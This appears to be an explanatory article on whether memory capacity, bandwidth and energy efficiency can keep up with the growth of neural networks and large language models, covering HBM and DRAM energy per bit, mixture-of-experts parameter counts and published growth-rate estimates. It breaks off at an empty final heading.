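# Whether memory and energy efficiency can keep pace with the growth of neural networks

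## What is being compared: model size, memory and energy

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. The best-known image classifier of 2012 had 60 million parameters, and the largest language models reportedly have a trillion or more. Each parameter takes up memory, and moving it from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic uses energy. Whether hardware can keep pace with the growth of neural networks therefore depends on memory as much as on processors.

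### Parameters and the trip from memory

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. A layer of the network receives a list of inputs, a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. To produce the layer's first output, the processor multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

b₁ = f(W₁₁a₁ + W₁₂a₂ + W₁₃a₃ + …)

Each output has its own row of weights, so each weight is used in exactly one multiplication each time the layer runs. *EIE* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a chip for running compressed networks and gives a typical example. A layer with about four thousand inputs and as many outputs has 16 million weights, which take up 64 megabytes at 32 bits each. Running that layer once takes 16 million memory reads for 16 million multiplications.

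The arithmetic units hold only the few numbers they are working on, and the weights stay in memory. For each new input, the processor usually has to fetch all 16 million weights again, because it has overwritten its working storage with the weights of other layers. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, slide a small set of weights across the picture, so each fetched weight serves many multiplications. Fully connected layers, like the one in the example, do not reuse weights this way, and language models consist almost entirely of such layers.

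A model's size in memory is its parameter count times the number of bits per parameter. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Quantisation, storing each parameter in fewer bits, would shrink that to 35 gigabytes at 4 bits and reduce the traffic from memory in proportion. A mixture-of-experts model passes each piece of text through only a few of its many parallel blocks of parameters, so most of its parameters are idle at any moment. Engineers therefore distinguish a model's total parameters, which the memory must hold, from its active parameters, which the processor must fetch. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion total parameters and 12.9 billion active ones.

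### SRAM, ordinary DRAM and HBM

SRAM (static random-access memory) is on the processor chip. Each cell stores one bit, typically in six transistors, and the processor can read it within nanoseconds. Those transistors take up chip area that could otherwise hold arithmetic circuits, so even a large processor has little SRAM compared with the size of a modern language model.

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit using only one transistor and one capacitor, which holds a tiny charge. It is far denser and cheaper than SRAM, and manufacturers make it on separate chips. Ordinary DRAM comes as DDR modules, which plug into the circuit boards of servers and desktop computers, and as LPDDR, a low-power version for phones and laptops.

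High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but the manufacturer stacks several memory dies, connects them vertically through the silicon, and places the stack right beside the processor. *Next-Generation 3D Memory in the Works* (Feldman, 2016) described a link 1,024 bits wide for each package, eight times as wide as was then usual for graphics card memory. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the width to 2,048 bits.

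In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) give rough figures for the DRAM types. Bandwidth here means the number of bytes that move between memory and processor each second.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W |

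The HBM4 stack holds less than the DDR5 module but delivers 32 times as much data per second. This is why HBM became the main memory of AI chips despite its price.

Cerebras and Groq designed chips to hold the whole model in SRAM and so avoid DRAM. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and that both companies had to add external DRAM. According to *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised inference chips, serving a large model from Groq's SRAM takes a large number of chips just to hold the model. SRAM also draws power while idle, because its transistors leak current. In the simulations of *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), larger on-chip buffers raised the total energy of running a language model because their leakage outweighed the savings from shorter running time.

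### Joules, watts and picojoules per bit

The joule is the standard unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by one metre. The watt is a unit of power, the rate of using energy: one watt is one joule per second. Moving a single bit takes so little energy that engineers count it in picojoules (pJ), trillionths of a joule. Energy per bit and power are linked by one equation:

watts = bits per second × joules per bit

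A trillion bits per second at one picojoule per bit takes one watt. Memory makers quote bandwidth in bytes, and a byte has eight bits, so the HBM4 stack's 1,638 gigabytes per second is about 13 trillion bits per second. Dividing its 40 watts by that rate gives about 3 picojoules per bit.

Han and colleagues used the same conversion to show why phones at the time could not run a large network from DRAM. Reading one 32-bit weight from the low-power DRAM they considered took 640 pJ, or 20 pJ per bit. A network with a billion connections, running 20 times a second, needs 20 billion such reads per second. At 640 pJ each, that is 12.8 watts for memory access alone, well beyond what a mobile device can supply.

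Some authors prefer the inverse quantity, memory energy efficiency, in bits per nanojoule (1,000 picojoules). Dividing 1,000 by this figure gives picojoules per bit, so 100 bits per nanojoule is 10 pJ per bit and 200 bits per nanojoule is 5 pJ per bit.

### How a language model uses its memory

A language model handles text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word. It runs in two phases. During prefill, the processor works through all the input tokens at once, so each weight it fetches serves many tokens, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Patel and Singh point out that the processor then uses each loaded weight only once per step, while much of its arithmetic hardware stands idle. Engineers use the term "memory wall" for this state, in which data movement rather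 than arithmetic limits speed.

Decode also needs the KV cache, which stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far in each layer of the model. The processor reads the cache again for each new token, and the cache grows with the length of the text. In Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, it takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. A text of 4,000 tokens needs about half a gigabyte, and one of 128,000 tokens would need 17 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of the weights.

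A server can process several requests together, so that it reads the weights once for all of them. The number of requests is called the batch size. With a batch size of 32, reading Llama 3 8B's 16 gigabytes of weights once produces 32 tokens, or half a gigabyte read per token. Each request still has its own KV cache, though, and at 4,000 tokens the server must read another half a gigabyte from it for every new token, however large the batch. Batching also makes users wait for one another. Han and colleagues considered it unsuitable where a delay is dangerous, as when a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians.

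### How Xu and colleagues posed the question in 2018

*Scaling for edge inference of deep neural networks* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, *Nature Electronics*, 2018) compares the growth of networks with the improvement of memory, starting from the needs of small devices. Edge inference means running a trained network on the device that collects the data, such as a wearable sensor, a drone or a car, because sending the data elsewhere would take too long or expose it. Such a device has a fixed chip area and power budget, whereas a data centre can add chips and buy more electricity as its models grow.

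One chart shows parameter counts by year on a logarithmic scale, from LeNet-5, a 1998 network that read handwritten digits, to the designs of 2017. Another compares the parameter counts of leading entries in ImageNet, a yearly photograph-labelling contest, with their top-five error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among a network's five best guesses. The error fell by about 30% a year, from 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012 to 3.08% for Inception-v4 in 2016. Parameter counts rose exponentially as error fell, both in the earlier designs and in the later ones, which the chart separates by the more efficient structure that GoogLeNet used in 2014.

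They compared this with the bits per nanojoule of the DRAM and SRAM used with CPUs, GPUs (the graphics processors that run most AI) and dedicated chips. DRAM became more efficient from 2012 to 2015, as manufacturers shrank its transistors. After 2015, by their account, shrinking no longer improved its energy efficiency or density. They concluded that memory's energy efficiency "cannot keep up with the increasing size of a network", so the same task would need more and more energy and exceed the energy budget of a small device. They thought the remedies they surveyed, including compression and computing closer to the memory, would only delay the widening of the gap.

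The argument rests on the number of bits a network reads multiplied by the energy per bit. Xu and colleagues had no direct count of the bits, so they used the number of parameters, arguing that the two are highly correlated. The match is loose for the networks in their chart. AlexNet performs 1.4 billion operations per picture on 60 million parameters, about 23 for each, so the traffic inside the chip depends heavily on how often each weight is reused. Parameter count is a better guide for a language model in decode at batch size 1, which reads each active weight once per token, so the 2018 method suits today's language models better than the networks it was built on.

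Their evidence for a halt in DRAM efficiency is weaker than the chart suggests. Several of the memories on it, including DDR5 and LPDDR5, were not yet on the market. One of its sources is a 2016 tutorial at the Hot Chips conference, where manufacturers presented plans. In *Memory as We Approach a New Horizon*, Pawlowski (2016) of the memory maker Micron expected production of DDR5 in about 2019 and marked its details as subject to change. At the same tutorial, Kim (2016) of Samsung showed in *The future of graphic and mobile memory for new applications* that mobile memory was still improving. LPDDR4X used 18% less power than LPDDR4 at the same speed, and Samsung aimed for a further reduction of roughly 20% with LPDDR5. Together, the two steps would cut energy per bit by about a third.

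Much of the LPDDR4X saving came from sending signals at 0.6 volts instead of 1.1, not from smaller transistors. The saving is therefore compatible with the narrower claim that shrinking transistors had stopped helping, but not with the claim that energy per bit had stayed flat. The conclusion that memory efficiency lags model growth still holds in direction. Jouppi (2024), one of the designers of Google's AI chips, put the growth of ImageNet models at about 78% a year in the talk *The Big, the Small, and the Not Right at All*. To keep the energy for reading the weights constant at that rate, energy per bit would have to fall by 44% every year, but Samsung planned cuts of only about a fifth per generation.

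Xu and colleagues, citing Han and colleagues, describe an SRAM access as "two to three orders of magnitude more energy-efficient" than both a DRAM access and an arithmetic operation. Only the comparison with DRAM is correct. In Han and colleagues' figures for 45-nanometre chips, reading 32 bits from a small SRAM uses 5 pJ, while reading them from DRAM uses 640 pJ, 128 times as much. But an SRAM read uses more energy than multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers (3.7 pJ) or adding two integers (0.1 pJ).

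The chip that Han and colleagues designed supports this. It keeps all its weights in SRAM, but memory still takes 59% of the power of each processing element, against 13% for the arithmetic unit. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the next sentence of the 2018 article, which attributes most of the energy to DRAM and SRAM in about equal shares. The error has probably grown since. Jouppi estimates that arithmetic now takes about a third of the energy it took in 2014, while SRAM takes about the same. So moving a model from DRAM into SRAM, where it fits, removes most of the energy used by memory, but reading from SRAM still takes a large share of what remains.

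### Three tests of keeping pace

Xu and colleagues' chart concerns energy. A model can use little enough energy and still be too big for the hardware's memory, or fit in memory and run too slowly, so "keeping pace" has to be tested separately for energy, memory and speed.

- **Capacity** decides whether the model fits. The memory has to hold all the parameters, active or not, plus the KV cache of every request in the batch.
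- **Bandwidth** decides whether it runs fast enough. In decode at batch size 1, the number of tokens per second cannot exceed the bandwidth divided by the bytes that each token requires, mainly the active weights.
- **Energy per bit** decides whether running it is affordable. The bits read for each token, times the energy per bit, give the joules per token, and multiplying by tokens per second gives watts.

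By Ma and Patterson's figures, one LPDDR5 module, the kind of memory a phone has, is too small to run Llama 3 8B at 16 bits. The 16 gigabytes of weights practically fill the module, leaving almost no space for the KV cache or the phone's own software. If the model did fit, the bandwidth of 51 gigabytes per second would allow about three tokens per second, slower than most people read. The memory would draw 3 watts, a little under one joule per token.

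A 64-gigabyte DDR5 module has enough capacity for the model, but its bandwidth is the same, so the speed doesn't change, and the energy rises to nearly 4 joules per token. An HBM4 stack would hold the model with room to spare and allow about 100 tokens per second at 0.4 joules each. However, it would draw 40 watts at that speed, and Ma and Patterson rule out HBM for mobile devices.

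## How fast models have grown

Since 2020, the total number of parameters in the largest open models has risen, while the number active for each token has fallen, so there is no single rate of growth. The rate also depends on which models one compares, over what period, and how many bits each parameter takes.

### Sizes of landmark models

The table lists nine models that were among the largest or best known of their time, with parameters in billions.

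| Model | Released | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Bits per parameter | Weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 175 | 175 | 16 | 350 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1,800 (unofficial) | unpublished | 16 | about 3,600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 16 | 810 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 8 | 671 |
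| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 8 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | first half of 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 4 | 800 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 4 | 1,400 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1,000 | 52 | 4 | 500 |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed. The developers of the Chinese models published their own counts in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies that model's weights. Mistral's model changed slightly before its release. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported 49 billion active parameters for the preview, and three weeks later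 Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported 52 billion for the finished version.

Some values in the bits column are assumptions. The table assumes 16 bits for GPT-3 and GPT-4, the usual format when they came out, because OpenAI has published neither model's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 use 4 bits for most of their parameters and more for the rest, so their sizes in the table are lower limits. For Mistral Large 4, the table shows the compressed version, which runs on four Nvidia B200 GPUs, according to Stanciuc. Each GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the model's trillion parameters fit only at about six bits or fewer, and 4 bits is the most likely format.

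### Growth per year

To compare periods of different length, one converts each increase into a yearly factor:

growth per year = (later size ÷ earlier size)^(1 ÷ years)

Models grew 16-fold in the 6.1 years from GPT-3 to Kimi K3, or about 60% a year. This is somewhat slower than the 78% a year that Jouppi gave for ImageNet models. Other pairs of models give very different growth rates.

| Period | Years | Increase in total parameters | Growth per year |
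|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GPT-3 | 7.7 | 2,900-fold | 2.8× |
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 2.0 | 1,500-fold | 39× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (unofficial) | 2.75 | 10-fold | 2.3× |
| GPT-4 (unofficial) to Kimi K3 | 3.3 | 1.6-fold | 1.1× |
| Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 6.9-fold | 2.6× |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 6.1 | 16-fold | 1.6× |

GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, had 117 million parameters in 2018. Erdil rounds the growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3 down to 1,000-fold. The rows that run from GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024) to Kimi K3 differ because GPT-4, unlike Llama 3.1, was unusually large for its date. The six-year row is the most reliable of the six because it starts and ends with published parameter counts and covers both the fast and the slow years.

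Model size in gigabytes has grown even more slowly. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 at 4 bits, a fourfold increase, or about 1.26 times a year. Developers offset the rest of the growth in parameters by storing each one in fewer bits. They can hardly repeat this, because even going from 4 bits to 1 would only reduce the size fourfold again.

A trend line through many models avoids relying on two endpoints, but the result depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's database, the usual source for such lines, tracks over 3,700 models. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, was highly cited or historically significant, had over a million monthly users, or cost more than a million dollars to train. A small model can meet any of these criteria, so a line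 through notable models may not follow the largest ones.

In April 2026 the market research firm Omdia found that frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, far below any rate in the table, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 (reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum*, 2026). The starting year probably explains much of the low rate. Google's Switch Transformer, a research model from January 2021, already had about 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro five years later. Counting from Switch Transformer, there was no growth until Kimi K3, whereas counting from GPT-3, which is seven months older, there was a ninefold increase over the same period.

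The number of parameters needed for a given task is falling. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, discusses the "Densing Law", according to which the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every 3.5 months. Li gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 that matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on a general knowledge and reasoning exam. That tenfold reduction in three years is a halving about every 11 months, much slower than the law but still fast. The memory a phone needs to perform a fixed task therefore falls each year. The largest models keep growing because their developers want them to do more.

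### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights of both. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router. The router computes a score for each expert from the list of numbers that currently represents the token inside the model. The model runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A few shared experts usually process every token as well.

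During training, the router could send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained, so DeepSeek-AI adds a mechanism that balances the load across experts. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed function of the token's identity, rather than learned scores, chooses the experts.

Kimi K3's dimensions show how far this separates total from active parameters. According to Moonshot AI, 92 of its 93 layers contain experts, with 896 in each layer, of which a token uses 16. An expert works with three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, about 33 million in all. Multiplying these numbers gives:

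- all experts: 896 × 92 × 33 million ≈ 2.7 trillion parameters
- experts that one token uses: 16 × 92 × 33 million ≈ 49 billion parameters

The experts make up about 97% of the model, and each token uses fewer than 2% of them. Every token also uses attention, the shared experts and a few smaller parts in full, and these account for about 55 billion of the 104 billion active parameters.

Those 55 billion parameters also affect how many bytes each token needs. If Kimi K3 stored all its weights at 4 bits, its active parameters would take up 52 gigabytes, against 350 for GPT-3. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists attention and the shared experts among the parts that Moonshot left out of the 4-bit format. If these parts use 16 bits, the usual choice, the active weights take up about 135 gigabytes, with 24 for the other experts and 111 for everything else. That is roughly two-fifths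 of GPT-3's size, rather than a seventh. Using 16 bits for these parts adds only about 6% to the size of the whole model.

Erdil notes that the arithmetic needed for training is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens. This makes adding experts attractive to developers, because a model can grow with little extra arithmetic if it doesn't use more experts per token. The additional experts still take up memory.

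The additional experts help mainly by storing facts. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for only 41%. DeepSeek-AI reports a similar pattern within one family. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, scores lower on knowledge than the larger V4-Pro, but reaches comparable results on reasoning tasks when given more tokens for reasoning.

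Facts also seem harder to compress into fewer parameters than other skills. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that newer models stored no measurably larger share of the facts than older ones of the same size. Under the Densing Law, that share would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. A developer who wants a model to recall more facts without looking them up therefore has good reason to add parameters, and a mixture of experts adds them with the least extra computation.

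The active share of parameters has fallen from 28% in Mixtral 8×7B to 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 and about 3% in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Franzen describes this as a broader trend among very large open models. The fall seems to be levelling off. In the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, total parameters grew 2.8-fold and active parameters 3.25-fold. Mistral's active count also rose, from 41 billion in Large 3 to 52 billion in Large 4. Active parameters fell from 175 billion in GPT-3 to 32 billion in Kimi K2, then rose to 104 billion in Kimi K3. Anyone who plans hardware on the assumption that active parameters will stay constant is relying on a decline that has already ended in at least two model families.

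### The 240-fold extrapolation

Xu and colleagues' 2018 comparison of networks with memory was based on an exponential rise in parameters. The best-known later estimate of that rise is in *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024), by a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *AI and Memory Wall* fitted a line to the parameter counts of large language models between 2018 and 2022, leaving out recommendation systems, which can be far larger. By its fit, parameter counts grew 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled every two years.

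Articles often give the rate as 240-fold every two years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), for example, still uses that figure for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The figure is not in the 2024 paper and appears to come from an earlier version of the analysis that the group posted online in 2021.

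Since 2020, models have grown far more slowly than 240-fold or 410-fold every two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in June 2020. At those rates, the leading model of June 2022 would have had 42 trillion or 72 trillion. PaLM, the largest dense language model that Google described that year, had 540 billion. At the 240-fold rate, the leading model of June 2026 would have had 2.4 quintillion parameters (2.4 × 10¹⁸), nearly 900,000 times as many as Kimi K3 had in July 2026.

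The rate was so high because the fitted period began when language models were still small experiments. Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, OpenAI went from a model that fits on one consumer graphics card to one that needs a server full of GPUs. Repeating such a step every two years would soon have exceeded the budget of even the largest companies. Gholami and colleagues themselves wrote that growth at this rate would not be feasible for long. The error lies mostly with later authors, who presented a trend measured over four years as a law that still holds.

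### Epoch AI's case that growth had stopped

By the end of 2024, it had become plausible that the best models were getting smaller. Erdil argued that the growth trend had reversed after GPT-4, and that the best models were by then about a tenth of its size. Part of the evidence was that two open models, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

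Erdil had to infer the size of closed models from their speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for the newer GPT-4o, which ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second, two to three times as fast as the intermediate GPT-4 Turbo. Using a model of serving costs on Nvidia's H200 GPUs, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or some 200 billion parameters, with a possible error of a factor of two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, so Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion.

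Several causes favored smaller models. After ChatGPT, far more people used the models than developers had expected, and running them became a large part of the cost. Developers could then save money overall by training a smaller model on more text than would be ideal if only the cost of training mattered. They also used large models to teach small ones, a technique called distillation. The scaling laws, formulas for dividing a training budget between parameters and text, had also changed, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" version recommended fewer parameters and more text than its predecessor. Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer need cheap, fast tokens, which smaller models can provide. Training on synthetic data, text that other models write, let developers spend more on training without making the model larger.

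Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue, because the change of scaling laws could happen only once and better hardware would make larger models affordable again. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier sizes would grow by less than a factor of 10 in the three years after that generation came out. For the longer term, Erdil guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters would win out over models of 100 trillion, which would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens to run.

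### Renewed growth in 2026

Open models then grew quickly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The largest Chinese models before it were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The start-up MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion. Outside China, Mistral went from 675 billion parameters to a trillion in one generation.

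Omdia published its finding of near-stagnation three months before the largest open model yet came out. In BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell attributed the slowdown to agents, which improve their results by using software tools and so replace expensive GPU time with cheaper work on ordinary processors. These savings are a sound reason for a company to choose a smaller model, but they did not keep developers from building larger ones.

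Erdil's forecasts have so far done better than the extrapolations. Kimi K3 is about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4 reportedly was, which fits the expectation of slower growth. But the three-year window runs until about 2028, and the forecast that the next generation would be larger than GPT-4 mostly concerned closed models, whose parameter counts are missing.

### Closed models

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model without a published parameter count, as The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* notes, and Anthropic and Google do not publish counts for their leading models either. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for higher processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end. OpenAI gave no figures, so his remark is evidence of the company's intentions at the time, not of any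 model's size.

In August 2026, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, repeated a rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters and gave an estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5. It wrongly names OpenAI as the developer of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, so its numbers deserve little weight.

Li offers a more systematic estimate, based on the link between a model's size and its factual knowledge. Across 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly. Applying this relationship to the scores of closed models gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 2 trillion for GPT-5. The uncertainty is a factor of about three in either direction, and larger above a trillion parameters, where the fit relies on only two open models. The method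 underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, so Li treats the result for Claude Opus 4.8, 236 billion, as a lower limit.

The method also conflicts with the earlier estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the same line, Li's scores of 68.6% and 65.4% correspond to about 630 and 390 billion parameters. That would make GPT-4 a third of its rumoured size, and GPT-4o a little over half the size of GPT-4 instead of a ninth. Both estimates are within a factor of three of Erdil's, so the differences don't show that either source is wrong. But models may have shrunk much less in 2023 and 2024 than they seemed to, or GPT-4 may have stored less knowledge than its size allowed because OpenAI trained it on too little text. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

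These errors matter less over a long enough period. If GPT-5.5 had 4.7 trillion parameters in April 2026, parameter counts have grown about 1.8 times a year since GPT-3. Li's range for GPT-5.5, from 1.5 to 15 trillion, gives yearly rates between 1.4 and 2.1, which include the 1.6 for open models. Over two years, the same range would leave the yearly rate uncertain by a factor of three. The evidence therefore supports nothing more precise than growth of 1.4 to 2.1 times a year for total parameters. There is no comparable estimate for the active parameters of closed models, which determine how much memory traffic each token causes.

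## What a memory access costs compared with arithmetic

Each active parameter must be moved from memory to the arithmetic units, which usually takes more energy than multiplying by it. The difference depends on the type of memory, the number of bits and, above all, how many multiplications share one fetch. Reading a 4-bit weight from an HBM4 stack takes about 12 picojoules, while a graphics processor uses about 1.4 picojoules to multiply by it and add the result to a running sum. If 32 requests share the fetch, the memory energy falls to 0.4 picojoules per multiplication. Many papers give far larger ratios of memory energy to arithmetic energy, most of which go back to a table from 2014.

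### Why moving a bit takes energy

A chip represents a bit as a voltage on a wire, for example high for 1 and low for 0. The wire holds electric charge, so changing its voltage means pushing charge in or letting it out, and the resistance along the way turns the energy into heat. Each change takes

E = ½ × C × V²

C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wire holds per volt, and V is the size of the voltage step.

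A wire's capacitance is proportional to its length, so sending a signal along a wire twice as long takes twice the energy. Long wires also need drivers and repeaters to keep the signal readable. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) therefore models energy as proportional to distance raised to a power between 1 and 3.

The energy a wire uses is proportional to the square of the voltage. A wire with a capacitance of 0.8 picofarads takes 0.4 pJ at one volt and 0.1 pJ at half a volt. Lowering the voltage from 1.1 to 0.6 volts, as LPDDR4X does, would therefore save 70% of the energy on any wire. Samsung's LPDDR4X memory saved only 18% overall, because the lower voltage applied only to the signals between chips.

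The energy a read takes also depends on the data, because a wire uses almost no energy while its voltage stays the same. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the current that 36 HBM2 chips draw. The chips used 29.4% more power when every wire of one internal bus changed at each step than when the wires stayed constant.

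The memory cell itself uses very little of the energy in a DRAM access. A table in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists 0.01 pJ for storing a bit in DRAM and about 5 pJ per bit for a complete access, 500 times as much. According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), the difference comes from moving data between the cells and the outside of the memory. Manufacturers had designed memories to fit as many cells as possible, and had not always tried to minimise the energy used by internal transfers.

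Reading a bit from SRAM takes more energy in a larger block because the wires are longer. *Memory Wall is not gone* (Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu, 2025) reports that, in a 22-nanometre process, reading a bit takes about 0.005 pJ in a one-kilobit block and 0.08 pJ in a one-megabit block.

### One read through an HBM stack

A read begins when the memory controller, a circuit on the processor, activates a row of cells. Each cell in the row connects to a wire called a bitline and slightly shifts the wire's voltage. Sense amplifiers at the end of the bitlines turn these shifts into clear zeros and ones and hold the whole row. The controller then issues a read command for part of the row. Those bits cross the die to a strip of vertical connections, run down through the stack of dies to the bottom one, and leave through the interface to the processor. The controller has to reset the bitlines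 before it can activate another row in the same bank of cells.

Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, modelled the energy of each step in order to design smaller memory stacks.

| Step | Energy (pJ per bit) |
|---|---|
| Activating the row | 0.18 |
| Wires across the die | 0.2 per millimetre |
| Vertical connections | 0.148 per layer |
| Interface to the processor | 0.25 |

Adiletta and colleagues checked the model against a reported total of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Activation and the interface use only 0.43 pJ of that total, which leaves 3 pJ for movement inside the stack. A bit that passes through eight layers uses 1.2 pJ on the vertical connections. The remaining 1.8 pJ is enough to send it along nine millimetres of wire, a plausible route on a die about a centimetre wide. An earlier breakdown that they cite gives internal movement a smaller share, 74%,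 with 14% for the interface and 12% for activation. In both breakdowns, most of the energy goes into wires inside the memory.

The activation figure assumes that the processor reads long stretches of data in order, as it does with weights. A program that used only a tenth as many bits from each row would need ten times as much activation energy per bit, or 1.8 pJ.

Measurements on real chips show that a single average can hide large differences in power use between memory types and between sequences of reads. Olgun and colleagues found that HBM2 draws 3.1 times as much current when reading as when refreshing its cells, which lose their charge within milliseconds. In an older type of ordinary DRAM, refresh draws more current than any other operation. The researchers also wrote a sequence of reads that used 23.6% more power on average, and up to 35.4% more, than the most demanding test in the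 official HBM2 specification.

In tests of three Nvidia H200 GPUs, each GPU's HBM3E memory drew up to 248 watts, about 35% of the GPU's power budget, while running a program designed to draw a lot of power. Nvidia rates that memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so each bit took at least 6.5 pJ, nearly twice the 3.44 pJ that Adiletta and colleagues used. Such a test should give a high result, but a figure for energy per bit can evidently be off by about a factor of two for a particular program.

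### Energy per bit by type of memory

The table extends the earlier HBM4 calculation to the other memories in Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, including ordinary flash storage and high-bandwidth flash (HBF), a proposed memory that stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies.

| Memory | Power (W) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Energy per bit (pJ) | Energy to read a 4-bit weight (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
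| HBM4 stack | 40 | 1,638 | 3 | 12 |
| HBF stack | under 80 | 1,638 | under 6 | under 24 |
| LPDDR5 module | 3 | 51 | 7 | 29 |
| DDR5 module | 12 | 51 | 29 | 118 |
| Flash card | 50 | 4 | 1,560 | 6,250 |

DDR5 and LPDDR5 store data in similar cells and deliver the same bandwidth here, but DDR5 uses four times as much energy. Much of the difference comes from the path between memory and processor. Signals to a DDR5 module pass through a socket and several centimetres of circuit board, and the module carries extra components that draw power. Manufacturers solder LPDDR close to the processor, and it runs at lower voltages. HBM has the shortest path, and each of its many wires can run at a moderate speed.

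These values apply to memory running at full bandwidth. Refresh uses energy even when no data moves, so a memory that is idle part of the time uses more energy per bit. Other estimates of HBM4's energy differ from the 3 pJ in the table.

### The table from 2014

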